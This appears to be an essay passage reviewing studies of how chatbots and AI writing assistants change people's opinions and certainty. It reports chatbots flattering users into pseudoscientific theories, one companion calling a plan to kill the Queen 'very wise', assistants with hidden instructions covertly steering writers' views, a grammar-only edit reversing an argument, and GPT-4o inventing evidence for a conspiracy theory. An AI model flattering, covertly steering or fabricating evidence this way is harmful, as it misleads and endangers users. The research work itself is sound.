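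Most of the conversations were brief. Conlon and Schwardmann's lasted three minutes on average, Eder and colleagues' lasted three to five, and Naveed and Fain's averaged 3.4 exchanges. The researchers measured certainty soon afterward, so we don't know whether any increase would have lasted until a meeting the next week. A person who forgot the facts might return to her old level of confidence. She might also remain surer, which would be worse because she could no longer check what her confidence rested on.

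*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is one of the few projects that followed people for longer. It reports five studies with a total of 3,075 participants, and one of the studies lasted three weeks. However, it examines how people approach their closest relationships, not how sure they remain of an opinion. Repeated use might make people a little more certain each time, or they might get used to agreement and stop responding to it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that their results changed over ten tasks in a single session, but one session is too short to settle the question.

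### When greater certainty is a mistake

Participants who learned relevant facts may have had good reason to feel surer, although Rathje and colleagues use the word "overconfidence" in their title. Others may have rated themselves more certain because the conversation helped them work out what they thought. Someone who had only a vague unease about immigration and can now name the policy she objects to might call herself more certain without believing the evidence has become stronger.

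This defence is less convincing because of how the agreeing chatbots selected facts. Rathje and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and the agreeing chatbot supported each participant's side. If both sides became equally more confident about a factual question, such as whether stricter gun laws reduce deaths, the group as a whole would become overconfident, as with the managers who leaned in opposite directions. But support for gun control also depends on how much people value safety and the freedom to own guns, which no fact can settle.

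The imagined quarrels come closer to having a right answer, because Reddit users had agreed that the person was in the wrong. Participants who read an endorsing reply moved away from that verdict. However, a majority on Reddit can be mistaken, and the researchers had no such verdict for the real quarrels. Some participants in those quarrels may have been right to hold their position, and a critical chatbot may have persuaded them to apologize when they had no reason to.

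Tasks with a known answer allow a more direct test. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, people who used an ordinary chatbot became more confident, although few found the rule. The results were less extreme in Conlon and Schwardmann's objective tasks, such as working out a tax bill, where the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate as well as more certain. The more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty more and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

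## Writing one's opinions with AI

The manager asked for a finished page, but she could have written it herself in a word processor with an AI assistant that suggests how to continue each sentence. Writing an argument can affect people differently from reading one, because people who argue for a position sometimes persuade themselves of it.

### Persuading oneself

In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students take turns giving a short talk from a prepared outline while others listened. Each talk argued for a prediction the students did not share, such as a fall in the number of cinemas. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the prediction than the listeners did. Two years later, King and Janis found that students who improvised a talk changed their minds more than students who read a script aloud. Janis's explanation, known as biased scanning,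 is that people who have to make a case search for points in its favour and neglect the rest.

Tory Higgins and William Rholes reported a related effect in 1978, which they called "saying is believing". Students read about a man whose behaviour could seem either good or bad, then described him to someone they thought liked or disliked him. They slanted their descriptions to suit the reader, and later their own memories and opinions of the man leaned the same way. Students who wrote no description showed no such change.

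Another explanation is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, according to which people who are unsure of their attitudes infer them from what they do, much as an observer would. If the manager has just written four paragraphs against remote work, she may conclude that she feels strongly about it.

This suggests that writing her own page could make her more confident. But the students argued for predictions they doubted or described a man they had never met, whereas she would be writing what she already thinks. Koriat and colleagues found that having people write down a reason for an answer they had already chosen hardly affected their overconfidence.

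### What the assistant takes over

A common model of writing divides it into finding ideas, putting them into words, typing them and judging the result. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI assistant changes this process. They had 19 people write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that suggested text whenever they paused. They then replayed each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking.

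The suggestions often arrived before the writers had finished a thought. One complained, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers then had to decide whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort than coming up with their own idea. Many saw nothing wrong with sentences they would not have written themselves, so they accepted them. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up with criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong". An assistant can also replace a writer's reasons without changing her position. Another writer already shared the assistant's critical view but would probably have given a different reason for it.

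The writers still felt in control because they could delete anything. Some took the good prose as a sign of knowledge. Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment and found that people wrote more about a topic when the assistant had suggested it, even after allowing for the text they had accepted directly.

If people persuade themselves by searching for reasons, they should persuade themselves less when an assistant does the searching. Accepting its sentences is a little like reading aloud from King and Janis's script. However, the assistant could also give the writer reasons she would not have found herself.

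### Assistants that favour one side

The earlier experiment was the first to show that an opinionated writing assistant can change both what people write and what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant that had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

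Judges who did not know the writers rated every sentence. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness explains only part of this, since participants on average wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The assistant still influenced people who spent four to six minutes writing, about half as much as those who finished in under 160 seconds.

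In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts were modest, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Few people noticed the slant. Among those who probably already agreed with the assistant, only 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed.

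Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because stating an opinion first might have committed people to it. By then the assistant had slightly influenced their answers, so the experiment can't show clearly whether people who already agreed with the assistant became more extreme.

A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*, addressed some of these problems. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions in favour of testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without an assistant. Compared with writing alone, the suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a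 point on a five-point scale, more than the list did.

This suggests that co-writing does more than inform people. But the list appeared once, at the start, while the suggestions kept appearing as people tried to think, so timing and repetition could also explain the difference. The roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words also moved towards the assistant's view. They can't have inferred their opinions from accepted text, though they may have put the assistant's ideas in their own words. They also chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

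The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, those with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

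Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. Besides self-perception and biased scanning, she mentioned cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust an attitude to fit what they have written. The experiments also measured only short-term effects.

### Edits that change the message

An assistant can also alter an opinion when the user only wants better prose. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute told nine LLMs to turn human-written texts on 13 contested topics into better social media posts while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. They then used a set of automatic classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

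The LLMs tended to shift posts in the same directions, towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty, as The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) summarises. Asking an LLM for its opinion would not reliably reveal how it edits. The LLMs' stated opinions correlated only moderately with the direction of their edits (r = 0.41), and on atheism they expressed a positive view but tended to edit against it.

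These edits can strengthen or weaken the writer's view. An LLM that moves posts towards feminism will tend to make a supporter's post stronger and a critic's post milder. The main analysis left out edits that crossed the midpoint, since few people would publish a post that contradicted their own view.

Small shifts can grow as people read one another's posts. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, an edited post expresses the opinion

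*m* × (writer's opinion) + (1 − *m*) × (the AI's preferred opinion)

Suppose *m* is 0.9, the AI's preferred opinion is 0.8 and the average user starts at 0.4. One round of editing moves the average post to 0.44. If users then repeatedly update their opinions, giving 30% weight to their starting opinion and 70% to the edited posts they read, the average opinion settles at about 0.48, so the final shift is nearly twice the shift from the first round of editing. In simulations on real network data, the shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the average change from a single edit.

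The 8.9 comes from a simulation of social influence, not from measurements of real people. In the simulation, edited posts affect only those who read them, so it does not test whether a writer comes to believe the edited version of her own post.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to an LLM. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were neutral nearly 70% more often. This is evidence against the idea that LLMs generally make written opinions stronger, but participants chose how much to use the LLM, and those with no firm opinion may have relied on it most.

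Abdulhai and colleagues also had LLMs edit student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for them. An LLM told to correct only the grammar reversed the reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but deleted the "perhaps".

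### When the assistant writes up the user's own view

The experiments with biased assistants show people moving towards the assistant's opinion, whereas the manager's chatbot adopted hers. Ordinary assistants may often adopt the writer's opinion too, since Jakesch and colleagues found in early tests that GPT-3 followed writers who argued strongly for one side. They had to insert extra hidden instructions to keep it on its assigned side.

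No experiment described here tests whether an assistant that develops a writer's own opinion makes her hold it more firmly. The idea that it does is an extrapolation from experiments on persuasion, which measured people's positions, not how certain they were of them. The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues included participants' opinions from before the task, but the shift Dolan reports is an average, so it doesn't separate people who already agreed with the assistant from people it persuaded.

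The closest evidence comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each proposition. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the participant's rating, reasons or paragraph, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

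Over 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing who had written them. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on scales from 0 to 100. The increase in confidence was 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed among the least confident and only 2.6 for those who had already seemed very confident. Chance variation in the ratings and the limited room at the top of the scale may explain part of that difference. Still, a hesitant writer like the manager would probably get back a paragraph that sounded more confident than her own.

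The writers edited only 23% of these paragraphs, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own. In just over half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better. Yet most writers disliked the idea of AI making their political views seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, a warning that AI tends to do this had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

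If people come to believe what they say, those who approve an overconfident version of their opinion might become surer of it. But Röttger and colleagues studied how writers appeared to readers, not how sure the writers were.

Some apparent exaggeration also comes from how AI reads a text. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write short arguments from assigned positions on 112 propositions, then had each LLM infer the positions from its own arguments alone. When GPT-5.4 wrote from the position "agree", it correctly identified that position only 15% of the time. For seven of the nine LLMs, the most common error was mistaking a moderate position for the extreme one on the same side.

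Nine people then read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether the use of AI should be abandoned. When GPT-5.4 had written from the position "disagree", it consistently rated its own arguments as "disagree strongly", but most of the human readers did not. This comparison covers only one proposition, but it suggests that a chatbot's summary could make the manager's memo seem more extreme to her colleagues, even if she had worded it carefully.

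### Whose text it feels like

Whether people persuade themselves with AI-written text may depend on psychological ownership, the feeling that a text or idea is their own. If the manager sees the page as the chatbot's work, she has less reason to infer her attitude from it or to change her attitude to match it.

AI assistance usually reduces writers' sense that a text is their own. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter, in varying order, with AI suggestions. Participants rated their ownership of the two AI-assisted texts 0.85 to 1.0 points lower than that of the email on a seven-point scale. Some of this difference could be due to the type of text, because everyone wrote the email without AI and the other two with it. Ownership of the AI-assisted texts was about 0.43 points higher when the suggestions imitated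 the writer's style.

People may also be less inclined to act on words they don't feel are theirs. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of personal goals when an LLM had written them, and that ownership predicted whether they later began to act on their goals. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a study with 54 participants, people who wrote essays with an LLM felt less ownership of them and were less able to quote from them. If the manager can't remember what was on her page, it is less likely to shape how she sees herself.

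But people can feel that an idea is theirs even if the words are not. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, interviewed 18 writers and distinguished between ownership based on style, concepts and effort. The manager might feel that the sentences belong to the chatbot but the claim about remote work is entirely hers. If self-persuasion depends on owning the claim, using the chatbot's wording will not stop her from persuading herself.

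How she uses the assistant should matter too. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, describe earlier work in which suggestions of whole paragraphs reduced writers' sense of ownership more than suggestions of single sentences did, and longer prompts increased it. In their own experiment, 29 people wrote prompts for short stories. When they had to hold down a button or move a slider to submit a short prompt, they wrote longer ones and felt more ownership of the stories. But everyone used the normal button first, so practice may have contributed.

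In a second experiment, AI suggestions for expanding the prompts made them even longer but did not increase ownership. Ownership seems to depend more on people's own thinking than on the number of words. Participants in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) likewise defined ownership partly by whose ideas and thinking had shaped the text.

Self-persuasion is therefore likeliest when the manager types out her own reasons, accepts short suggestions that sound like her and reworks the result. It is less likely when she types one line and receives a page. But the page may then exaggerate her view more. Röttger and colleagues compared how much AI changed readers' impressions, averaged over 20 qualities such as clarity, confidence and extremity:

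| What the writer gave the AI | Average change in readers' impressions (0–100 scales) |
|---|---|
| A rating of agreement only | 10.5 |
| Reasons in bullet points | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph to "improve" | 6.0 |
| A full paragraph to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

A writer therefore probably feels least attached to the texts that change her message most. Even if a text doesn't feel like her own, its reasons could still convince her, as they might in anything else she reads.

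The effect of the AI also depends on what the writer would have done without it. If she had written the whole page alone, she might have persuaded herself just as much, or got stuck and become less sure. By doing the work for her, an assistant could lead her to persuade herself less than she would have alone, even while it strengthened her case with new reasons.

Using AI later in the writing process might help. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with enough time who got access to an LLM only late in the task wrote less one-sided essays than people without one. Of the 48 people in that group, 15 made their essays less one-sided after they got access. Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete projects, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. If the manager did the same, she could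 compare her draft with the chatbot's version and see whether it had removed a "perhaps". She would still have to look for such changes, since the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues also wrote their own paragraphs first and usually preferred the AI's.

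## Researching a question with AI

So far the manager has known which side she wanted the chatbot to take. Suppose instead that she has a month before the meeting and wants to find out whether remote work lowers productivity. She types a question, asks follow-up questions, reads a summary of the research and decides when she knows enough. Even if she is willing to change her mind, what she already believes can influence each step.

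### The wording of the question

Someone who suspects that remote work lowers productivity may search for "remote work problems" instead of "remote work and productivity". Leung and Urminsky (2025) argue in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that people's search terms lean towards what they already believe. Search tools that return the most relevant results then give them information that leans the same way.

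In one of the 21 studies, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote what they would type into Google to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the search terms leaned to one side. The direction of the terms was weakly correlated with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was higher (0.34) when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they chose their search term to confirm what they believed, so people can bias a search without meaning to.

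The researchers randomly assigned people to search for biased phrases such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the phrase they had used, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In a follow-up on caffeine, everyone saw the same balanced results, whichever phrase they thought had produced them. Their beliefs did not differ, so what mattered was the results people read rather than the phrase itself.

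Chatbots had a similar effect. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposing queries. The answers acknowledged the other side, yet the two groups' beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy ended up about half a standard deviation apart.

These experiments exaggerate the everyday effect, because most people's own search terms are less one-sided. In a more realistic study, 751 people looked up the health effects of caffeine, some using their own search terms and others searching for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own terms, people who started one point more favourable to caffeine than others were still 0.64 points more favourable afterwards, on average. With the balanced term, the difference was 0.55 points. People's earlier beliefs therefore kept most of their influence even when everyone used the same search term. Some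 of that influence may have been justified, since people can have good reasons for their earlier beliefs.

Leung and Urminsky also tested whether a chatbot could correct for a narrow question. They had 793 people write their own question about how age affects mental abilities. One version of the chatbot gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave a balanced answer of similar length that included several perspectives. People who received the balanced answer came away with a more positive view of ageing minds (3.98 compared with 3.40) and found the answer just as useful. The study did not establish which view was more accurate, and it measured people's beliefs but not their confidence in them.

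### Follow-up questions

A conversation gives the manager more chances to steer the search. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, an early test of this, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and write a short essay about it. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, with similar numbers for and against.

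| Average result | Web search | Chatbot | Chatbot with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries supporting the person's view, minus queries opposing it | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Essay sentences supporting the view, minus sentences opposing it | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Change of opinion towards the person's own side (6-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Extra agreement with an article on the person's own side (5-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

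Chatbot users asked more one-sided questions than search engine users. They made about 3.5 queries each, so the imbalance amounts to roughly one extra query supporting what they already believed for every two people. Their opinions and essays did not become more one-sided than those of search engine users, perhaps because the chatbots had instructions to stay neutral.

After the search, participants read two new articles, and chatbot users favoured the one that agreed with them by a wider margin than search engine users did. Sharma and colleagues see this as a sign of polarisation, which might make someone's next search more one-sided, but one session can't show whether that happens. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot that shared users' opinions made their queries even more one-sided.

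Research on ordinary web use is more encouraging. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, found patterns consistent with individual LLM users exploring more of the web. But they don't necessarily see more opposing views, because the manager could visit ten new websites that all say remote work is harmful. People who take up LLMs may also be more curious to begin with.

### Reading a summary

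Even with a neutral question, the manager has to choose between reading several sources and reading a chatbot's summary of them. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared these ways of learning in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, summarised in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Participants reported developing shallower knowledge from LLM summaries than from web search, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun attribute this to the fact that people who search the web have to find sources and put the information together themselves, while an LLM does this work for them.

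The difference also showed in the advice participants wrote about what they had learned. In one experiment, 1,501 people judged this advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found LLM users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). However, PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the researchers paid participants whether or not their advice was good. Someone who had to defend her conclusions at a meeting might read a summary more carefully.

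These experiments are evidence of shallow learning, but not of overconfidence. Participants who used an LLM said their knowledge was shallower, so they seem to have been at least partly aware of the problem. The manager would be overconfident only if she learned less from a summary and didn't lower her estimate of her knowledge to match.

A study described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned* comes closer to showing such a mismatch. Undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported becoming more mentally engaged, but they did worse on tests than students who used traditional study methods. If they judged their learning by how engaged they felt, they would have overestimated it. But *The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 that all associate LLM use in education with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge, although the research is young and its methods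 vary.

### Illusions of understanding in science

Scientists have more training in research than the manager, but they may make similar mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes three ways scientists who rely on AI could believe they understand more than they do.

The illusion of explanatory depth can arise when a scientist mistakes a good prediction for an explanation. Suppose an AI model predicts with 97% accuracy which of a company's projects will finish late, but has learned only that late projects generate more emails. A researcher who sees that accuracy might conclude that she understands why projects run late, even though sending fewer emails would not make anyone finish sooner.

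Scientists under the illusion of exploratory breadth think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI can help them test. For instance, a researcher could ask an LLM to simulate a thousand employees answering a questionnaire about remote work. Because this would be cheap and quick, researchers in her field might come to study whatever simulated employees can answer and neglect what they could learn only by spending months in an office. Messeri and Crockett point to a similar change that occurred when online studies became popular in social science. Questionnaires, which are easy to put online, became more common, while direct measures of behaviour became less common.

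The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. For example, a journal might use an AI to choose which papers on remote work to publish, hoping to avoid its editors' biases. If the AI had learned from past editors' decisions, it could repeat their preferences while appearing impartial.

Messeri and Crockett make an argument about what could happen, but they do not measure what scientists believe. Much of their psychological evidence comes from people who aren't scientists, such as web users who overestimated their own knowledge after searching. Later experiments on whether ChatGPT inflates students' confidence in their own explanations have had mixed results.

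The finding that LLM users may explore more of the web is compatible with the illusion of exploratory breadth, because individuals can explore more while their field explores less. Suppose ten laboratories each study two topics, with no overlap, so that the field covers twenty. If AI lets each laboratory study four topics, but all of them choose from the same eight, the field now covers at most eight. A scientist who looked only at her own work would see that she was studying more topics, but not that the field had narrowed.

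Scientists with different backgrounds can catch one another's mistakes, and Messeri and Crockett worry that science will lose this protection if everyone relies on the same few AI tools. A defender of AI could also reply that human editors and researchers have biases, so AI should be compared with them and not with perfect objectivity. This is a good argument against banning AI from science, but Messeri and Crockett do not propose a ban. Better AI models would make fewer mistakes, but scientists might also trust them more and check them less.

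### Conversations that end in a discovery

Most people stop researching a question when they run out of time or feel they have an answer, but some users carry on for weeks or months and come to believe they have discovered something important. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Nine people's logs contained new pseudoscientific theories.

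One user discussed physics with a chatbot and, because of an error in its explanation, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. When they decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them. Another became convinced that they had found a new branch of mathematics, while the chatbot compared them to geniuses. A third asked for mind-blowing insights about reality and received a new physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together.

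The researchers used an LLM to label the messages. It classified more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic and 37.5% as attributing great significance to the user or the user's ideas. Chatbots often restated an idea, extended it and then told the user that it was unique and had grand implications. These replies combined elaboration and flattery, so the logs can't show which did more to convince people. Chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against what the user believed. In one conversation about whether AI is sentient, a user brought up articles and other people's accounts that suggested it isn't, and the chatbot explained them away.

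These cases show that a chatbot can keep developing a false theory over a very long conversation and that a person can come to believe it. They also show in detail what such conversations look like, which the simulations by Chandra and colleagues could not. They don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers looked for people who had suffered harm and left out logs without signs of delusion.

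We also can't tell from the logs whether sycophancy caused the delusions. Researchers would need to compare them with similar logs from people who had long conversations about physics and came to no harm. If the chatbots attributed great significance to those users just as often, something else must have made the difference, such as loneliness or an existing illness. Conversations did tend to continue for longer after chatbots sent such messages, but an excited user may both invite praise and keep talking.

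The percentages are rough. In a check of 560 messages, human raters agreed with only 183 of the 299 labels the LLM had applied, so some of the reported rates may be too high. Of the chats where the researchers could identify the model, 81% were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. They also found sycophancy and delusions in chats with GPT-5, but had too little data to compare the two models.

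The philosopher Osler argues in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in a journal in 2026) that people and chatbots can build false beliefs together. A notebook can store someone's mistaken idea but can't reply, while a friend who hears it may look worried or ask an awkward question. Osler suggests that a chatbot combines the two roles. It helps people record and develop their thoughts, and it also feels like someone who shares their view of the world, which can make a private belief seem more real.

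Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had discussed his plan with a chatbot companion, which called it "very wise". A psychiatric assessment found that he was psychotic, so his case is weak evidence about most users. But Osler thinks the same process can happen in milder forms, such as when someone describes a family argument to a chatbot and comes away convinced they were the rational one.

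She imagines asking a chatbot how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. The chatbot treats the inheritance as real and suggests talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer, though it can't tell whether the money exists. Fact-checking would not solve this, because so much of what people tell chatbots about their lives appears in no public record. Similarly, the manager's chatbot has only what she tells it about the two late projects. If she never mentions that a client kept changing the brief, it can't take that into account.

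Osler explains how ordinary conversations could strengthen false beliefs, but she does not measure how often they do. Readers can also accept most of her account without thinking that a belief can be spread across a person and a machine. The simpler view is that people hear a chatbot repeat their own account of events with additions and mistake it for independent support. On either view, the manager should be wary when a chatbot agrees with her about events that only she has described to it.

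### Checking a theory without relying on its wording

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. To an outsider, this might have looked much like the case of the user who thought they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, because both had worked with a chatbot and come away with an extraordinary result.

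The difference is that nobody had to judge Alpöge's proof by how convincing it sounded. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results, however well or badly the step is explained. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with his own computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

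A successful check is therefore very strong evidence. A false statement could pass only if the checking software had a fault or someone had translated the statement into Lean incorrectly. People still have to check the translation, which is easier for a famous conjecture than for a theory that a user and a chatbot have just invented. Lean could confirm that the user's theorems followed from their definitions, but not that the theorems were new, important or true of the physical world.

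A person can also be certain of a result without understanding it. If a computer had checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician could know that the hypothesis was true without being able to explain why. She would be overconfident only if she assumed that being certain meant she could explain it. Messeri and Crockett worry that AI will help scientists produce more but understand less, and this could happen even with results that are beyond doubt.

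History, policy and social science have partial checks, but no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. If a chatbot explains the outbreak of a war by quoting a minister's letter, a historian can check in the archive whether the letter exists and contains those words. She can't check as directly whether the letter mattered more than a hundred others that the chatbot left out. A document discovered later may be a better test of the explanation, because nobody could have chosen it to fit.

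Social scientists and governments can sometimes run a trial. Suppose a company randomly assigns teams to work from home or in the office. If remote work really lowers productivity, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and if it doesn't, there is a 5% chance of finding a drop by chance. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16, so a manager who was 60% confident that remote work lowers productivity should become 96% confident, even if the researchers write up their findings badly.

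But the result is much weaker evidence if someone selected it from several. An AI could quickly measure productivity in ten different ways and report whichever measure made remote work look worst. If the ten measures were independent, at least one would show a harmful effect by chance about 40% of the time. Even if a real effect were certain to show up on at least one measure, the likelihood ratio would be only about 2.5, and the manager's confidence should rise to 79%. For this reason, researchers often register their measures and predictions before they collect data.

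The manager could do something similar with her company's records. If remote work causes delays because new employees get less training, remote teams with new employees should have missed more deadlines than remote teams without them, and the gap should be smaller among office teams. She would need to write this prediction down before looking at the records, because afterwards a chatbot could explain almost any result just as fluently.

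## Conversations and methods that reduce unwarranted confidence

A chatbot can argue against the manager's view as fluently as it can argue for it. When researchers told chatbots to argue against people's beliefs, those people became less confident, and in some experiments the drop was much larger than the increase agreeable chatbots had caused. Other researchers have tried less direct methods, such as showing people the case for and against an AI's answer, or having them explain what they have just read.

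### Arguing against a conspiracy theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The LLM GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, and participants rated the statement from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). People who rated it below 50 left the study. The rest had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo that took about eight minutes. For most of them, the model was instructed to argue against the theory and was given their reasons and rating. It discussed an unrelated topic with the control group.

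In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points. In the second, the falls were 19% and 3%, a difference of 12.3 points. The researchers followed up with participants from the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found no significant return towards the old belief. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original ratings, the effect would have been 12.7 points. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

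Most participants became less sure of their theory but did not reject it. After the conversations in the first experiment, 27% rated their theory below 50, so nearly three-quarters still thought it at least as likely to be true as false.

Their lower confidence was almost certainly closer to what the evidence supports. Most theories of this kind are false, and the chatbot did not need false claims to argue against them. According to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot claims they evaluated as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand have since posted a correction archive for the study's data, and its summary still gives a reduction of about 20%.

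Several later experiments looked for the cause. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. Nor does the effect depend on people's respect for machines. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 955 people, found it even when participants thought the AI was human. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the result to theories rooted in centuries of prejudice.

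The method also works on theories that are only days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments from the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). The participants already held conspiratorial views about these events. Those who discussed their views with an LLM ended up believing them less than those who talked about something else or read a fixed fact sheet. Unlike a fact sheet, a conversation can answer the particular reasons a person gives, but it may also simply hold people's attention for longer.

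### Many facts, true or false

A 2026 study by Costello and colleagues tested an LLM that argued for or against conspiracy theories. They conclude from this and other research that conversational AI persuades mainly by supplying many relevant facts. Political opinions seem to move less than beliefs about conspiracies. Jones and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hackenburg and colleagues as typical of experiments in which an LLM shifts agreement by about 10 percentage points.

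Each conversation in the 2026 study contained about 35 claims, 12 or 13 of which were checkable and bore directly on the theory. Nobody can check a dozen claims mid-conversation, so invented facts can be as persuasive as real ones. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o argued for this with made-up evidence.

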